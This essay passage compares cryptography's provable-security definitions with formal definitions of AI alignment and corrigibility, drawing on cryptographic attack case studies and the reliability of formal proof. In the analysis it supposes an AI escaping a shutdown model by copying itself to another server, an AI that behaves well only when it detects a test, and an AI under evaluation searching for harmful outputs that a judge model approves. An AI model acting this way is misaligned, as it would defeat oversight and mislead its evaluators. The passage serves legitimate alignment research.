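The models found real flaws in the early rounds. One model challenged the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" by describing a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself, and all five human judges accepted the example. In the chains of 50, the share of counterexamples accepted by Opus 4.5, acting as judge, fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their rated accuracy stopped improving after the second round. Showing the models earlier attempts didn't help.

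The flat accuracy ratings suggest that the definitions had not become hard to fault, even though fewer attacks succeeded. The judge, Opus 4.5, was also lenient. On 60 counterexamples from early rounds, it accepted 60%, while the five humans accepted 32% on average. The humans often disagreed with one another too, so some of the difficulty of judging counterexamples lies in the concepts.

These models are now well behind the best available, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. But anyone automating the repair of alignment definitions should watch for the same pattern, in which each repair adds a clause for the latest case. Bellare and Rogaway, by contrast, answered Rackoff's counterexample by removing a restriction.

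## How far the comparison with cryptography holds

Rogaway credits definitions with making cryptography a science. He guesses that they could do the same for other areas of computer science, though he admits he has no particular evidence for this. By 2004, roughly half of the papers at the field's top conferences followed the tradition of defining a goal, describing a scheme and proving that the scheme meets it. Some of the resulting methods had also reached everyday software, including the one web browsers used to authenticate messages.

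In his 2025 talk *Cryptography and AI*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan argues that cryptographers can contribute to AI definitions, a habit of asking what an adversary wants and can access, and proofs by reduction, which show that anyone who breaks a system could also solve a problem believed to be hard. After describing several attacks on the filters and monitors that guard AI models, he remarks that there is still no definition of alignment. He also warns that cryptographers may have to think differently, because they put theory first and assume the worst, while AI research is empirical and optimistic.

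Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, argues in an interview with Will Petillo that experiments may show a steady trend, but without a theory nobody knows whether it will continue in more capable systems, and by the time anyone sees it break, it may be too late. She wants a rigorous definition of an aligned agent, and then algorithms proven to meet it, either unconditionally or, as in cryptography, assuming certain well-supported conjectures.

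These are reasons to try the method, but they don't show that it will work. A security proof is useful only if its definition captures what people care about, its hardness assumption is true and its mathematical model matches the real system. Alignment has trouble meeting all three conditions, and cryptography also has more trouble with them than its reputation suggests.

### Human values inside the definition

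The secrecy game doesn't depend on what anybody values, because the challenger only compares two bits, and everyone can see who won. Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution both depend on U, the human's true utility, which is what people doubt an AI has learned. Obedience doesn't mention U, but it depends on what counts as shutdown, which nobody has settled for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building.

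Shafi Goldwasser, who introduced semantic security with Micali, originally wanted to apply cryptographic tools to alignment. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she says she doesn't know what "aligning with human values" means, "since human values seem to be a moving target".

Cryptography also starts from human wishes. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) says that cryptographers take people's desire for privacy as given, and that rigorous analysis can't determine what anyone wants. But cryptographers can define security without knowing what each user wants to hide. Semantic security protects every function of the message, so it covers both a user who needs to hide a price and one who needs to hide a name.

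Some work on alignment, like security definitions in cryptography, covers a whole class of cases without listing them. Carey and Everitt's non-obstruction test covers every change in what the human wants that leaves the human vigilant. Kalai (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describes a way to combine AI models. Its guarantee holds whichever outputs are considered unsafe, so nobody has to list them in advance.

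An encryption scheme can hide everything about a message except its length without becoming less useful. But an AI that does anything useful changes the world, and for any change we can write a utility function U under which it is a disaster. A definition that protected every possible U would rule out all useful work, so Carey and Everitt have to restrict the changes they consider. Their restriction refers to vigilance, which makes the definition depend on the human's actual U again.

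Another reply is that computers can now learn what people value. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that much of the thinking about AI risk assumed nobody could convey their values to a computer, and that language models have made this assumption false, though it adds that being tractable does not mean the problem is solved. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* includes the suggestion that values might be complex and fragile but almost entirely deducible from training data, in which case a definition would only have to point to them.

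This could spare us from writing U down, but a proof also needs U to be right in unusual cases. If a language model decides who wins a security game, an attacker or the AI under test can look for harmful results that the model approves, and a theorem about approved results would not rule those out. A cryptographic game that decides the winner by comparing two bits doesn't have this problem, because nobody can fool the comparison.

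Flaws in today's alignment definitions are a weaker objection to the comparison, since cryptography's early definitions were bad too. Goldreich describes one that required only that an adversary be unable to find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unchanged meets it. Another required only that an adversary be unable to recover the whole message, so a scheme could leave the first half unencrypted and still meet it. People proved that schemes met such definitions, and attackers later broke the schemes. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) reports that even IND-CCA, at the top of the encryption graph, contained discrepancies that Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz pointed out only in 2009.

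Cryptographers could repair these definitions because they agreed on the counterexamples, for instance that a half-encrypted message is not private. But people may well disagree about whether an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone is a counterexample to a definition of safety.

### What alignment could rest on

Cryptographers have to assume something even when they use reductions. Goldreich explains that reductions are still useful because people can judge a simple claim, such as "this function is hard to reverse", much better than a claim about a complicated system. An alignment proof would need a similarly simple claim that many people had tried to refute.

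An example from Vaikuntanathan's talk shows how far this can go in machine learning. An embedding turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. An attacker may look for two very different pictures with nearly the same list. In the proposed defence, a trained network produces a long list, and multiplying it by a random matrix then compresses it. If the entries are whole numbers within a fixed range, anyone who finds two distant lists that the matrix brings very close together has solved a problem that Vaikuntanathan and his co-authors conjecture to be hard. They had to propose this new assumption because the usual cryptographic ones didn't suffice, and Vaikuntanathan invites people to break it.

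The reduction covers the matrix but not the trained network. If the network gives a dog and a fire engine nearly the same list, the matrix won't separate them. The same limit applies to the signed "carry on" messages in the obedience game. The claim that nobody can forge a message reduces to the security of the signature scheme, but no known reduction shows that a trained AI will shut down when the messages stop.

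Kalai's proposal reduces the safety of a group of models to the safety of its best member. A simple version shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose two models give an output y the probabilities p₁(y) and p₂(y), and the combined system chooses y with probability proportional to the smaller of the two. Let Z be the sum of these smaller probabilities over all outputs, which measures how much the models overlap. Then for any set S of unsafe outputs,

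Pr[the output is in S] ≤ min(P₁(S), P₂(S)) / Z,

where P₁(S) and P₂(S) are the models' own chances of an unsafe output. If Z = ¼ and the safer model is unsafe once in a million outputs, the combined system is unsafe at most four times in a million. If the models have no outputs in common, Z = 0 and the system has to abstain.

The assumption that at least one of these models is safe is simple, but it has been tested far less than the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. It may also be least reliable where people need it most, since models trained on similar data can share a fault.

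The two fields also differ in whom hardness hinders. In cryptography it hinders the attacker, but the hardness results in alignment, such as Nayebi's theorem on detecting violations of corrigibility and Ball and colleagues' theorem on filters, have mostly hindered the overseer. In *What AI Cannot Solve*, Zhang (2026) proposes looking for new cryptographic foundations in problems that no algorithm can solve in general. But he acknowledges that being unsolvable in general wouldn't make the particular cases used in a cryptosystem hard, just as Nayebi's theorem doesn't prevent overseers from verifying particular agents.

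### When a hardness assumption fails

Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be false. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard ones, with a proof that originally came from an AI model. One assumption was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but it takes at most about n^1.9992. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps, and the new exponent is 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring overhead. The practical effect is negligible, but any theorem that relied on the old exponents now rests on a false assumption.

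Those assumptions mainly supported claims about how slow other algorithms must be. The assumptions behind encryption are being tested too. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that an internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it threatens nobody at present, and three companion papers support the security of such systems. A panel of cryptographers still advised organisations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that a single break wouldn't defeat them all. Zhang points out that existing security definitions cover AI attackers because they cover every efficient adversary. In his view, the doubt is about the hardness assumptions.

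The implications between definitions would still hold even if every scheme now in use failed. The proof that IND-CCA2 implies NM-CCA2 turns any successful tamperer into a guesser with half the advantage, without assuming that any problem is hard. The separations do need an assumption, that at least one scheme meets the first definition, because each separation is proved by modifying such a scheme. Any such scheme will do, so if factoring became easy, a scheme built on lattices could replace one built on factoring. A separation would fail only if no scheme met the first definition, since a definition that nothing can meet implies every other.

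Carey and Everitt's results need even less. The implications they prove follow from the definitions, and their witnesses are small chatbots that we can check by hand. Cryptographers' way of ranking definitions therefore carries over to alignment much better than their way of proving that a particular system is secure.

### Proofs that missed real attacks

A proof can be correct and its assumption true, and the system may still be insecure because the mathematical model left something out. Koblitz and Menezes tell the story of Bluetooth, whose makers ship enough products each year for about half the world's population. When two devices pair, they agree on a secret key as follows, slightly simplified:

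1. Each device picks a secret number and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. It sends the resulting point, which has coordinates (x, y), to the other device.
2. Each device multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both arrive at the same new point, and its x-coordinate becomes the key.
3. Each device displays a six-digit number calculated from the x-coordinates of the two points they sent and some random values. The owner confirms that the numbers match.

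In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this Bluetooth pairing method was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation. An attacker between the devices changes the y-coordinates of both public keys to 0. The six-digit numbers still match because they depend only on the x-coordinates. But multiplying an altered key by any even number gives the point at infinity, which many devices represent as zero. In the quarter of cases where both secret numbers are even, both devices adopt the key 0, which the attacker knows.

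Lindell's proof treated the points as abstract objects without coordinates. In his version the six-digit number depended on the whole point, so the owner would almost certainly have noticed the attack. Alignment models simplify in similar ways. Carey and Everitt represent shutdown as a single variable, S, and a real AI might exploit something S leaves out, such as a copy of itself on another server.

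Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio found a different kind of gap in 2021. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, and some schemes save time by returning approximate answers. In a toy version, the secret key is a number s. The encryption of m is a pair (a, b) with b = m + e − a·s, where a is random, e is a small error and all arithmetic is modulo 101. Decryption calculates b + a·s, which gives m + e.

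Let s = 7, a = 5, m = 20 and e = 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Then b = 87 and the decrypted answer is 21. If the owner publishes that answer, an eavesdropper who has seen the ciphertext can calculate a·s = 21 − 87 = 35 and divide by 5 to get the secret key.

The scheme that Li and Micciancio attacked did meet IND-CPA, but under IND-CPA the adversary never sees a decrypted answer. This doesn't matter for schemes that decrypt exactly, because an adversary who knows the original messages can work out the answers without help. Li and Micciancio proposed a definition in which the adversary also sees the decrypted answers. IND-CPA implies this definition if decryption is exact but not if it is approximate, and people had overlooked that condition.

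The random-oracle model, which assumes a shared random function, can fail even more completely. Rogaway notes that Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed a scheme that is secure in this model but insecure once any real function replaces the random one. In simplified form, the construction adds a trapdoor to a secure scheme. Anyone may submit a program, which the scheme runs on the program's own text. If the output equals the shared function's value for that text, the scheme reveals the secret key. Each attempt almost certainly fails when the function is random, because its value is unpredictable, but an attacker can always succeed against a real function by submitting its code.

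This scheme in effect detects whether it is in the idealised model, and it is secure only when it is. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test would have the same structure.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers disagree about what these failures mean. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing papers. They prefer the word "argument" because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty and don't expect to read one.

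After their article appeared online in 2006, Goldreich replied that critics were blaming the proofs for faults in the definitions. In his view, cryptography needs rigour more than any other field does. An attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer never imagined, so the designer's intuitions about normal conditions are a poor guide.

They also disagree about systems that differ slightly from the one in the proof. According to Goldreich, Koblitz and Menezes are willing to assume that a modified scheme is secure if the change looks insignificant. He objects that nobody understands why the original scheme is secure except through its proof, so nobody can tell by intuition which changes are safe. The Bluetooth case supports him on this point, since replacing whole points with their x-coordinates must have looked insignificant. It also supports Koblitz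 and Menezes, because a published proof gave people confidence in a product it didn't cover.

Goldreich would abolish the random oracle model because people mistake it for evidence about real systems. Rogaway had already argued in 2004 that the standard model is unrealistic too, since it ignores the information that real computers leak through their timing, power use and radiation. By 2019, Koblitz and Menezes credited proofs with ruling out whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. But they added that designers sometimes complicate a protocol to make a proof work, which creates new weaknesses.

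Goldreich's objection applies to Kosoy's fallback proposal. She hopes for a theory of deep learning, or for new algorithms that people understand well enough to prove things about. As a fallback, researchers could prove that simplified algorithms are aligned and then argue that practical systems are analogous to them. Goldreich rejects inferences like that last step. The analogy might still be the best evidence available, but it wouldn't prove that the practical system is aligned.

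### Dai and Christiano

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed online what cryptography's record means for alignment. Christiano's method was to look for plausible stories of how a proposed algorithm could fail and revise the algorithm until he found none. He compared this with early cryptography, when people told stories about how someone might learn a secret, before definitions such as semantic security emerged.

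The comparison had made Dai much more pessimistic, and he asked why it hadn't had the same effect on Christiano. He cited examples from cryptography and asked what Christiano would do if nobody could become very confident that the definitions, assumptions and proofs were right.

Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and that the flaws persist because people don't prioritize fixing them. He guessed that someone already knew of a material weakness even in the security proof for SSH, a standard protocol for logging in to remote computers. He also doubted that the two kinds of analysis are alike, because alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating an adversary than about resisting one. Before deploying a dangerous system, he would want proofs where possible, along with tests that use hostile inputs and deliberately worsened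 training. But he said he might become more pessimistic if he reviewed cases where analyses had failed in subtle and surprising ways.

The Bluetooth attack partly supports each of their views. Cryptographers already knew in 2009 that devices should check whether a point lies on the right curve, so a theorist could have described the attack, as Christiano would expect. Yet nobody published it for nine years, even though billions of people used Bluetooth. Christiano's other doubt seems stronger. If training never produces an AI that looks for gaps in its overseers' model, a gap like the one in Lindell's proof is less dangerous. But someone would first have to show that training has avoided this, and human attackers would still look for such gaps.

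### Proving the wrong statement

Computers can now check proofs for mistakes. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step. But it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what people meant to formalise.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults. A computer could certify 398 of these as defects, such as false theorems or theorems with contradictory assumptions. These counts aren't error rates, because the variants overlap. Some faults come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 = 0.

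Research projects have the same problem. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) examined ten formalisation projects on faster multiplication. The platform marked five as "Proved", but only three established the full claim, and the other two covered special cases. In a separate session, an AI model produced 21 correct theorems that brought it no closer to its target.

A formal statement can be too strong or too weak, and the two errors need different checks. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), an AI prover exposed statements that were too strong by disproving them. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, that lacked a necessary assumption. Disproving statements can't reveal one that is true but too weak. For example, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 holds for all non-negative numbers. If someone formalises it only for numbers of at least 1, the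 statement is still true, so Lean will accept a proof of it.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. AI models can do this, as they did for the lattice papers that Martin reports on, but they make mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged properly formalised had been weakened. GPT-6 Sol never made that error, but it recognised only 52.4% of the correctly formalised statements.

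Alignment theorems can also rest on definitions that are too broad or that nothing can satisfy. Nayebi's definition of a working off switch, taken literally, counts a switch with a cut wire as working, and Lean would accept a proof that used that definition. A definition of instructability with contradictory conditions would be just as bad, because "every instructable policy is beneficial" would then be true only because no instructable policy existed. We could catch the second error by also proving that at least one useful policy meets the definition, but catching the first requires someone to think of a counterexample such as the cut wire.

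Auditors of formal mathematics can compare the Lean version of a conjecture with the original, because mathematicians already agree on what the original means. But they would have to settle what "the human would be better off if the AI stopped" means before they could check a formal version of it.
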